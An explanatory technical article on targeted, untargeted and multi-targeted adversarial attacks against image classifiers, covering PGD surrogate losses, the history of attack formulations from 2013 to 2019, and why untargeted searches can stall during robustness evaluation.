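# Targeted, untargeted and multi-targeted adversarial attacks in robustness evaluation

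## What the three formulations ask for

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a procedure for finding a small change to an image, often too slight for a person to see, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers use such attacks mostly to measure robustness. They attack a trained classifier on a set of test images and report how many it still gets right. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier predicts a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. A multi-targeted attack runs a series of targeted searches, each toward a different wrong class, and counts any wrong answer as a success.

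Sometimes the choice of formulation depends on what an attacker would want. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, gives the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. But someone measuring the robustness of an image classifier usually wants to know whether any allowed perturbation causes an error, and in that case choosing a formulation means choosing how to search for one.

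### The classifier, the budget and the score

A classifier with $C$ classes takes an image $x$ and computes one score, called a logit, for each class, $z_1, \dots, z_C$. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, without changing their order. The true class is $y$. The attacks discussed here are mainly white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network completely and can compute how each logit changes with each pixel.

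The attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ to the image as long as its size, measured in a stated norm, stays within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the budget limits the change to each pixel value, but any number of pixels may change. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Carlini and colleagues concede that this setting is highly limited and does not perfectly match real-world threats. They defend it because it is well defined and a classifier that fails here will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats.

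Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which the attack finds no error within the budget. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack finds errors for 40 of those, its measured robust accuracy is 50%. This figure is an upper bound on the true one, because the attack may have missed errors. A stronger attack can find more of them and so give a lower figure for the same classifier. A high score may therefore come from a good defense or a poor attack, and *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) warns that a weak search can give a false sense of security.

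### One step of the search

Whether the classifier is wrong is a yes-or-no matter, and a yes-or-no function gives a search no slope to follow. The attacker therefore replaces it with a surrogate loss, a smoother function of the logits that tends to rise as the image nears an error, and climbs that. The usual way to climb is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The steps go uphill, but the name has stuck.) For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the step

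$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left( x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(x^{(k)}) \right) \right).$$

A forward pass through the network gives the logits and the loss $L$. A backward pass gives the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, under a budget of 8, a pixel that began at brightness 100 can't exceed 108, so if a step takes it from 107 to 109, the projection returns it to 108.

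An attack repeats this step tens or hundreds of times. It often begins at a random point inside the budget, and each new run from another starting point is called a restart. None of this depends on the loss used in the formula.

### Three losses built from the same differences

For each wrong class $i$, the logit difference $z_i - z_y$ is the amount by which that class's logit exceeds that of the true class $y$. The classifier errs exactly when at least one of these differences is positive (ties aside). The common surrogate losses use these differences in different ways.

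A targeted search toward a named class $t$ climbs one entry and ignores the rest:

$$L_t = z_t - z_y.$$

The margin loss, an untargeted loss, takes whichever entry is largest at the moment:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

It is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. (The later DLR loss divides this margin by another gap between logits, so that rescaling all the logits leaves it unchanged.) Cross-entropy, the loss with which most classifiers are trained, blends all the entries:

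$$L_{\text{CE}} = -z_y + \log \sum_{i} e^{z_i} = \log\left( 1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{z_i - z_y} \right).$$

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which shows that a step lowers the true class's logit and raises every wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's current probability. With the margin loss, a step raises only the logit of the leading wrong class. That class can change between steps, which changes the direction of the search. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), a paper on attacks without gradient access, likewise describes the margin loss as picking out the nearest competitor dynamically. A targeted search keeps the same target class even when another wrong class is closer.

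Only the margin loss matches the untargeted goal exactly. Cross-entropy can be higher for an image the classifier gets right than for one it gets wrong. With three classes, one perturbed image might have probabilities of 0.34 for the true class and 0.33 for each of the others. The classifier is right, and the cross-entropy is 1.08. Another might have 0.45 for the true class, 0.55 for a second class and almost zero for the third. The classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. A perfect maximizer of cross-entropy would choose the first image and miss the error. This seems to matter less in practice than the example suggests, since Gowal and colleagues found that the two losses do about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead in some cases.

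A positive logit difference for a target class doesn't guarantee that the classifier predicts that class. Suppose a search toward "frog" on a picture of a cat ends with logits of 2.0 for cat, 2.3 for frog and 2.6 for dog. The logit difference between frog and cat is +0.3, so the classifier is certainly wrong, but it predicts "dog". An attacker who needs the answer to be "frog" needs a stricter loss, $z_t - \max_{i \neq t} z_i$, which compares the target with every other class and here equals −0.3. *Square Attack* (2019), a paper on a black-box random-search method, gives this as the direct adaptation of the margin to targeted attacks. If an evaluation only counts errors, the stricter loss uses part of the budget to push dog below frog, which doesn't increase the count.

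### Exchanging the maxima

The margin is the largest of the logit differences. An ideal untargeted attack would find the perturbation at which that largest difference is greatest. An ideal multi-targeted attack over all the wrong classes would find the best perturbation for each class separately and then keep the best class. The two results are equal:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \max_{i \neq y} \left[ z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta) \right] \;=\; \max_{i \neq y} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \left[ z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta) \right].$$

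To see why, imagine a table with a row for every allowed perturbation, a column for every wrong class, and the logit difference in each cell. Taking the largest value in each row and then the largest of those gives the same result as doing this by column, because both find the largest value in the table. This holds for any network, whether or not it is linear, smooth or well trained. If one maximum is positive, so is the other, and the two attacks would then find errors on the same images and report the same robust accuracy.

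The literature sometimes treats the two sides as the same. In its table of attack losses, *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) gives the multi-targeted attack in the left-hand form, with the maximum taken over perturbations first and over classes second. The accompanying text, however, describes the right-hand procedure, which runs a separate attack on each class and succeeds if any of them does. The difference wouldn't matter if the maximization were exact.

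The same equality holds for attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, rather than for any error within a fixed budget. The distance to the nearest error of any kind is the smallest of the distances to each wrong class. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in a footnote to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an untargeted attack is a more efficient, but often less accurate, way of running a targeted attack for every class and taking the closest result. Since the two minimum distances are equal, the loss of accuracy must come from the search.

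PGD searches locally, so it is not guaranteed to find the maximum over all allowed perturbations. It follows the slope from a starting point and stops when it runs out of steps or the slope gives no further gain. On the left-hand side it climbs a single surface, the upper envelope of all the logit differences. On the right-hand side it climbs $C-1$ surfaces, one at a time, and a climb can stall on one of them where it would have kept rising on another. We can't tell from the identity which side a local search will handle better. The right-hand side takes more computation, with nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in a thousand classes. A fair comparison therefore has to give the untargeted attack as many forward and backward passes, usually through extra restarts.

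In 2017 there was some reason to think that local search worked well enough for the difference not to matter. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended far apart but with very similar loss values and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist that such attacks rarely reach. They varied the starting point but always maximized cross-entropy, so they left open whether a different loss would help.

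By 2019 Carlini and colleagues, a group that included Mądry, were advising evaluators to try both kinds of attack. In theory, they wrote, an untargeted attack is strictly easier than a targeted one, yet targeting each of the wrong classes sometimes gives better results in practice. (Carlini and Wagner had called untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful", which sounds like the opposite and isn't. An attacker who can produce any chosen error has more power than one who can produce only some error, and has the harder task.)

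### Goal and search

The word "targeted" is used for two separate decisions, the attack's goal and its search, which causes much of the confusion in this subject. The goal determines which predictions count as success. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) expresses it as a set of classes, which contains only the chosen class for a targeted attack and every class except the true one for an untargeted attack. The search is the optimization process, and the surrogate loss determines its direction. An evaluator can pair any goal with any search, though some pairings work poorly.

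A multi-targeted attack searches towards specific target classes, but its goal is untargeted. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the target serves only to guide the trajectory and that any misclassification along the way is admissible. The pseudocode of Gowal and colleagues puts the search and the goal on separate lines. One line moves the image uphill on the surrogate loss. Another checks the new image against the loss of actual interest, normally whether the prediction is wrong, and the procedure may stop as soon as it is. Gowal and colleagues can therefore call their MultiTargeted attack, which uses only logit differences, an untargeted attack.

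Suppose an evaluator runs three targeted searches on the picture of the cat. The search toward frog ends as described above, with dog as the top-scoring class.

| Search toward | Final prediction | Goal: any wrong class | Goal: dog | Goal: frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | dog | success | success | failure |
| frog | dog | success | success | failure |
| truck | cat | failure | failure | failure |
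| Result for the image | | error found | dog reached | frog not reached |

Every column describes the same runs. Under the first goal, the image counts as a failure for the classifier, and the evaluator could have stopped after the first search. Under the last goal, the classifier counts as having resisted the attack, although two of the three searches fooled it. The search toward frog doesn't reach frog, but it still counts as a success if the goal is dog. If the evaluator scores each search only by its own target, as is common for targeted attacks, one of the three succeeds.

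*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* reports these scores under different names. For attacks on a random target, it gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of attacks that produce exactly the target label. For untargeted and multi-targeted attacks, it gives accuracy under attack. Subtracting the success rate from 100% does not give accuracy under attack, because the success rate leaves out images that were misclassified as something other than the target.

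Some defenses give another reason to distinguish the attacker's goal from the search method. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which breaks a series of published defenses, finds that a good targeted loss is sometimes easier to write down than a good untargeted one. In those cases, targeting each incorrect class in turn works better, even if the attacker would accept any of them.

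### Two meanings of "top-k"

Attacking every wrong class takes a lot of compute when there are many, so evaluators often attack only the top-k targets, the $k$ wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. Scionis and colleagues, for instance, run targeted searches toward the nine most likely wrong classes but count any misclassification as a success. Here $k$ is the number of searches, and success still means that the top prediction is wrong.

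Other papers use "top-k attack" for a more demanding goal, controlling the $k$ highest predictions at once. Zhang and Wu's *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation* requires the $k$ highest labels to be $k$ chosen ones in a chosen order. The work was motivated partly by the fact that ordinary targeted attacks leave the true label ranked near the top. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the more compute-intensive setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack reached its target every time, yet the true label stayed among the five highest predictions in 87% of the cases, so a system that shows its user five suggestions would still have included it. *QuadAttack* (2023), which pursues the same ordered goal, gives the example of an attacker who rearranges the top three risk grades for a patient to delay treatment without producing an implausible list.

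This second meaning has an untargeted form as well. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) requires only that the true class drop out of the $k$ highest predictions. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers both forms for attackers who see only the output probabilities. Its untargeted attack must push the true label out of the top $K$, and its targeted attack must fill the top $K$ with a given set of classes, in any order. With $K = 1$, these reduce to the ordinary untargeted and targeted goals. From here on, "top-k" refers only to the choice of which classes to attack.

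## How targets were chosen from 2013 to 2019, and what the scores meant

The search that made adversarial examples widely known was a targeted one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would make the network answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

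Here $f$ gives the predicted class, and the last condition keeps every pixel at a valid brightness. To have a gradient to follow, they instead minimized $c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\, l)$. The second term falls as the network's confidence in $l$ rises, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily distortion is penalized. They had to solve the problem again for each value of $c$ they tried. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients, and the attack is named after it. The method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation.

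In the best-known figure from Szegedy and colleagues' paper, a network trained on ImageNet labels a whole column of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they instead reported how much distortion it took to reduce a network's accuracy to 0%, where any wrong answer counted. For one small network, the average distortion was 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

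### Dropping the target for speed

L-BFGS was slow. That mattered because researchers wanted to train networks on adversarial examples, which means generating new ones throughout training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the whole search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right).$$

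$J$ is the loss used to train the network, usually cross-entropy, and $y$ is the true label. The attack is untargeted and needs one forward and one backward pass. It uses the entire perturbation budget at once, like a PGD run with a single step of size $\epsilon$.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly in their inputs, so a linear approximation should be enough to fool them. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, their one-step attack makes the most damaging change the budget allows. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the targeted and untargeted problems are the same. With more classes, cross-entropy combines the logits of all the wrong classes, and the step can miss the nearest error even when every logit is linear. On MNIST, with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range, one step produced error rates of 99.9%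 on a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% on a deeper network.

After adversarial training, the deeper network's error rate under the same attack fell to 17.9%, but this figure may overstate the network's robustness. Carlini and colleagues later warned against using FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation, because its inventors meant it to demonstrate linearity and a network can learn to resist it without becoming much more robust to other attacks.

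### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, went back to looking for the smallest perturbation, but let the attack pick the class. At the current image, DeepFool approximates every logit by a linear function. It can then estimate how far away the boundary with each wrong class $k$ lies:

$$d_k = \frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\|_2}.$$

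Here $y$ is the class the network predicts for the clean image. The numerator is the gap between the logits, and the denominator is how much that gap can shrink per unit of distance. The attack moves to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, recomputes all the distances from the new point, and repeats until the prediction changes. It then scales the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across the boundary.

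The nearest class need not have the highest wrong logit. Say a picture of a cat has "dog" trailing by 1 and "truck" trailing by 3. If the dog gap closes at a rate of 2 per unit of distance and the truck gap at a rate of 12, the dog boundary is 0.5 away and the truck boundary only 0.25. DeepFool heads for truck, where the margin loss would begin with dog. (Attacks from the 2020s use the same linearized distance to rank target classes.)

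For a linear classifier, the first step solves the problem. It is equivalent to running a targeted search for every class and keeping the closest result, but it uses a formula instead of each search. In a real network, the estimates hold only near the current image, so the class that looked closest at the start may not be closest in the end. The algorithm never goes back to try the classes it passed over. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe it as greedy and say that it may not find the smallest perturbation.

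DeepFool did well against the other attacks of the time. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's length, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for FGSM. It took about a second per image, while L-BFGS took more than 50. The paper also has an early example of a poor attack leading to a wrong conclusion about a defense. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained this network further on FGSM examples, testing it with FGSM exaggerated the effect on robustness and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

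### The least likely class

Targeted attacks came back into use in 2016 because of ImageNet. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) turned FGSM into an iterative untargeted attack by repeating it in small steps within the budget. They considered such attacks sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose classes are few and distinct. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack could succeed by making the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which they found uninteresting. So they also targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability on the clean image, hoping to cause larger mistakes, such as classifying a dog as an airplane.

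Each step of this attack raises $\log p_t$, the log-probability of the target class $t$:

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_i e^{z_i}.$$

When the network assigns high probability to the true class, that class's term dominates the sum, and the expression is close to the logit difference $z_t - z_y$. If a third class later has the largest logit, the attack lowers that logit too.

The attack that targeted the least likely class found more errors than the other iterative attack, although one would expect that class to be the hardest target. In a second paper that year, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran both attacks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with the same step size and number of steps. They tested an ordinary network and one trained on one-step adversarial examples. The table gives the share of images that each network still classified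 correctly, so any wrong answer counts as an error.

| Budget (out of 255) | Ordinary network, untargeted | Ordinary network, least likely | Adversarially trained, untargeted | Adversarially trained, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 29.1% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 5.5% | 25.2% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 1.8% | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 25.9% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 1.5% |

With a budget of 16, the ordinary network still classified a quarter of the images correctly under the untargeted attack, but almost none under the attack that targeted the least likely class. The untargeted attack therefore missed errors that existed within the budget for at least 25% of the images. Raising its budget from 4 to 16 barely helped. Neither attack was strong by later standards (20 steps at the largest budget and no random start), but the comparison between them is fair, and it is early evidence that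 a targeted search can be the better way to find errors of any kind.

The figures are also relevant to the worry about sled dogs. At the largest budget, the ordinary network's top-5 accuracy was 28.8%, hardly above its top-1 accuracy of 25.9%. If the untargeted attack had mostly made the network rank a related breed just above the true one, the true class would usually have stayed in the top five. The small gap doesn't rule out confusions between breeds, because the attack keeps pushing the true class down after the first error.

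Kurakin and colleagues had a second reason to avoid the true label, an effect they called label leaking. A network they trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Their explanation was that a single step computed from the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network learns to infer the label from the perturbation. They advised against evaluating with one-step attacks that use the true label. This advice does not extend to all untargeted attacks, because the effect disappeared with iterative attacks. FGSM also remains untargeted under their suggested remedy, which replaces the true label with the network's prediction.

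It is less clear whether a target helps a one-step attack. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that plain FGSM did more damage than one-step attacks on the least likely class or a random one, both for an ordinary network and for networks trained on each of the three attacks. In Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet results, however, accuracy was slightly lower after one step toward the least likely class (27 to 31%) than after an FGSM step (31 to 37%). The number of steps mattered far more than either difference. At a budget of 16, Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept about 74% accuracy after one step toward the least likely class, but only 1.5% after 20 steps.

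### Best, average and worst case

By 2016, papers were reporting success at making a model predict a chosen class, the least likely class or any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner defined three scores according to how the target is chosen. In the average case, the attacker draws the target at random from the wrong classes. In the other two, the attacker tries every wrong class and reports the result for the easiest (best case) or the hardest (worst case). "Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view.

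Like the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, theirs minimized a distance term plus a constant times a loss, but it used a loss on the logits instead of cross-entropy. The search was thorough and took a lot of computation. In the experiment that compared loss functions, they tried 20 values of the constant for each target and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value. At that rate, targeting all nine wrong classes for one CIFAR-10 image would take 1.8 million steps.

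The average $\ell_2$ distortions, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, show how much the target matters.

| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | Hardest / easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |

All of these attacks reached their target every time. The CIFAR-10 ratio is probably a little too high, because the network was only 80% accurate and, as Carlini and Wagner point out, the best case requires no change when the network is already wrong. If the best-case average includes those zeros, the average for images that were originally classified correctly is nearer 0.21.

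The gap between the easiest and hardest targets also depends on the norm. On ImageNet, the $\ell_\infty$ distortion was 0.004 for the easiest target and 0.01 for the hardest. Under the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts the pixels changed, it was 48 pixels for the easiest and 5,200 for the hardest.

Attacking all 999 wrong classes on ImageNet was too slow, so Carlini and Wagner write that they approximated the best and worst cases with 100 random targets, although the columns in their results table read "Untargeted" and "Least Likely". A random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing the nearest class, and its easiest target will on average be about the tenth nearest. The sampled best case therefore overstates the distance to the nearest error, and the sampled worst case understates the distance to the farthest class. If they sampled this way, the true spread is wider than the table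 shows.

Only the best case matters for robust accuracy, because one reachable wrong class is enough for an error. The worst case measures whether an attacker can get any class they choose. A weak attack can therefore look excellent or useless depending on which case a paper reports. When Carlini and Wagner ran a targeted form of FGSM on MNIST, it succeeded on 100% of images in the best case, 42% in the average case and none in the worst case.

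They left untargeted attacks out of the study as a less accurate way to find the best case. Their results are consistent with that view. DeepFool needed an average $\ell_2$ distortion of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, against 0.17 and 0.32 for the best of their targeted runs. But the two attacks also differ in their optimizer and number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the use of targets.

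The work's main purpose was to test defensive distillation, a training method whose inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time. With distillation, the best-case $\ell_2$ distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.17 to 0.36 and the worst-case from 0.51 to 0.92, increases they considered marginal. The 0.5% rate had reflected the failure of particular attacks, which failed mostly because distillation inflates the logits until the softmax gradients vanish.

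### Random targets on ImageNet

The PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues took less computation and was untargeted. Carlini and colleagues call it nearly identical to the iterative attack of Kurakin and colleagues apart from the random start, and by 2019 they recommended starting with it for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. On small datasets, accuracy under untargeted PGD became the usual measure of a defense.

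Work on ImageNet often used PGD with a random target instead. The argument about sled dogs also applies here, since a class drawn at random from the other 999 will rarely be a near-duplicate of the true one. The argument is a reasonable one about which mistakes matter, but it doesn't justify trying only one class. An evaluator who wants to ignore confusions between similar breeds can exclude those classes and attack all the others.

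*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) added a term to adversarial training that encourages the network to give similar logits to a clean image and its adversarial counterpart. They reported that this raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%, the best result for any defense at the time. The 1.5% matches the figure in the table above for an adversarially trained network attacked toward the least likely class. If it came from there, the two accuracies were measured using different rules for choosing the target.

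Four months later, Engstrom and colleagues tested the ImageNet models that Kannan and colleagues had released. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), they used random targets and budgets of at most 16/255, which kept the test within the conditions of the original claim. They reported both the share of images still classified correctly and the share classified as the target class after the attack. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence and were still investigating the models when the re-test appeared. Carlini and colleagues list the re-test among the studies that exposed incorrect or incomplete evaluations, and cite it again when they warn that attacks with very few gradient steps take much more thought and care to get right.

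Mosbach and colleagues varied the number of attack steps, the step size and the number of restarts. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), they reduced the accuracy of a network trained with clean logit pairing, which pairs only clean images, from 62.4% to 4.1%. Kannan and colleagues had described this variant as competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. Adversarial logit pairing was more robust. One network trained this way kept 88.9% accuracy against the strongest attack, an improvement of 1.7% over adversarial training alone.

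Attacks that stopped too soon partly explain the logit-pairing scores. Engstrom and colleagues also objected that robustness to random targets is a weaker property than robustness to untargeted attacks, which would be true even if every search had converged. Suppose that for every image in a test set, allowed perturbations can reach 50 of the 999 wrong classes. The true robust accuracy is zero, but an attacker with a perfect search and one random target per image will reach that target only about 5% of the time. Some of the other searches may happen to cause a different error, which would also lower accuracy under attack. A hundred random targets per image would include at least one reachable class more than 99% of the time. If only one class were reachable, a hundred targets would still miss it about 90% of the time.

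Carlini and Wagner's measurements suggest that the problem occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a random target took three times the $\ell_2$ distortion of the easiest target they found. A budget between the two would often be large enough to cause an error but too small to reach the class that the evaluator happened to draw. The issue came up again in 2019, when researchers re-tested another ImageNet defense, the feature-denoising models.

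### The advice of 2019

Carlini and colleagues mildly recommend running both targeted and untargeted attacks and stating explicitly which kind is in use. They list this among the special cases in their checklist, which they say apply to a smaller fraction of evaluations, and they claim no more than that trying both "can be helpful". Their reason is that many untargeted attacks lower the network's confidence in the correct answer, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another one. The two are not exact inverses, so one may succeed where the other fails.

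The checklist from Carlini and colleagues also asks for results per example, so that an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. This affects how much an evaluator gains from running both targeted and untargeted attacks. Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly, and a targeted and an untargeted attack each fool it on 50 of them, with 30 in common. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they fool the network on 70 images, so the robust accuracy should be 30%. Carlini and colleagues note that, in practice, the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result.

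They did not say how many classes to target or which ones. They expected white-box attacks at a budget of 8/255 to converge within about 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. At those rates, one run toward each wrong class takes about 900 steps for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a million for an ImageNet image.

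## Why an untargeted search can stall

An attack that runs out of steps may miss an error that a longer run would find. An untargeted search can also stall at a point where no small change raises its loss, even though an error lies elsewhere within the budget, and extra steps don't help. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2019 that this happens even with a linear classifier, using sketches with one input and three classes.

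### One input and three classes

Suppose the attacker can shift a single input by an amount $d$ between −1 and 1, and the logits are

$$z_0 = 0, \qquad z_1 = -1 + 0.5d, \qquad z_2 = -7.8 - 8d.$$

The true class, class 0, has a logit of zero for every input, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ are also the logit differences, and the classifier errs when either is positive. $z_1$ is never positive, since its maximum is −0.5, at $d = 1$. $z_2$ is −7.8 on the clean image, but it rises steeply as $d$ decreases and crosses zero at $d = -0.975$, just before the end of the budget.

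| $d$ | Class 1 minus true | Class 2 minus true | Margin | Margin rises toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 | (end of budget) |
| −0.9 | −1.45 | −0.6 | −0.6 | the left |
| −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | either side |
| −0.5 | −1.25 | −3.8 | −1.25 | the right |
| 0 | −1 | −7.8 | −1 | the right |
| 1 | −0.5 | −15.8 | −0.5 | (end of budget) |

The margin is the larger of the two differences, and it is lowest at $d = -0.8$. To the right of that point, class 1 has the larger difference and the margin rises gently. A search from the clean image therefore moves right, raises the margin by 0.5 and stops at $d = 1$ with a margin of −0.5. An evaluator would count the image as robust. A different step size wouldn't help, because every step from that side of the lowest point goes right.

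A targeted search toward class 2 does not depend on class 1. Its loss has a slope of −8 everywhere, so the search moves left from any starting point and ends at $d = -1$, where the classifier is wrong. The search toward class 1 fails, but running both targeted searches, one for each wrong class, always finds the error.

An attacker who could try only one target would need to choose class 2, although class 1 has the higher logit on the clean image. DeepFool's distance estimate is smaller for class 2 (0.975) than for class 1 (2), so choosing the target by that estimate gives class 2.

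### What restarts can do

Restarts are the usual remedy for a stalled search. Here, only starts below $d = -0.8$ lead to the error, and they make up 10% of the allowed range. With $n$ uniform random starts, the untargeted search succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.9^n.$$

Two restarts use as much compute as the two targeted runs and have a 19% chance of finding the error. Reaching a 95% chance takes 29 restarts. In the milder of the two sketches by Gowal and colleagues, half of the starting points lead to the error, so two restarts succeed 75% of the time. In the more extreme one, they succeed 25% of the time.

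On a whole test set, this makes slow progress easy to mistake for convergence. Suppose that each of 100 images has an error to find, so true robust accuracy is zero, and that a single random start has a 50% chance of finding the error on half of the images and a 1% chance on the rest. Measured robust accuracy is about 45% after ten restarts, 41% after twenty, and still about 18% after a hundred.

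One-dimensional examples also make random restarts look more effective than they are. In a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker can change 3,072 values. Suppose that $d$ is an average over all of them, with equal weights that can be positive or negative. At a random starting point the contributions mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of $d$ is only $1/\sqrt{3 \times 3072}$, or about 0.01. A start below −0.8 would practically never occur, so a hundred thousand restarts would all end with the same margin of −0.5. This is an extreme case because real networks don't weigh their inputs so evenly, but cancellation happens in them too.

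Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, compared the logits of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at pairs of uniformly random starting points and found an average distance of 0.38. They then took a couple of gradient steps from each start in a random logit direction before attacking. This raised the average distance to 6.41, while the same number of ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43. With 20 restarts and the same total number of steps, the more varied starts lowered the measured accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45%. Evidently the ordinary searches had missed some errors only because they all started with similar logits.

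The final loss values in the 100,000 restarts by Mądry and colleagues may have agreed so closely because all the starts lay on the same side of a valley.

### Cross-entropy in the same example

Cross-entropy takes every wrong class into account, so one might expect it to notice class 2. Its gradient, which Croce and Hein write out in terms of the individual logits, can be rearranged as

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

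This is a sum of the gradients that the separate targeted searches would follow, each weighted by the current probability of its class. On the clean image, class 1 has a probability of 0.269 and class 2 a probability of 0.0003. The slope is therefore

$$0.269 \times 0.5 \; - \; 0.0003 \times 8 \; \approx \; +0.13,$$

and the cross-entropy search also moves right, away from the error. Class 2's slope is 16 times as steep as class 1's, but its probability is about 900 times smaller.

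Cross-entropy still does better than the margin here. As $d$ falls, class 2 gains probability quickly, and the two terms balance at about $d = -0.47$, well before class 2 takes the lead. All starts to the left of that point succeed, which raises the chance of success per start from 10% to 26%. The chance of success is 46% with two restarts and 95% with ten.

The advantage depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all three by ten changes no prediction, but it concentrates almost all the weight on the leading wrong class. The balance point moves to −0.77 and the chance of success falls to 12%, close to the margin's 10%. (Larger logits still can make the gradient vanish altogether, as with defensive distillation.)

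Black-box attacks have a similar-sounding problem, which *Opportunistic Target Selection* calls "class drift". An attack that only lowers the true class's probability doesn't determine which class gains it, so the perturbation wanders from one wrong class to another and wastes queries. The proposed fix is to run the attack briefly, then target whichever wrong class is leading. For one ImageNet network, this raised the success rate of Square Attack with cross-entropy loss from 85.0% to 98.0%. With the margin loss, the rate was 98.7% with or without the fix, because that loss already follows the leading wrong class.

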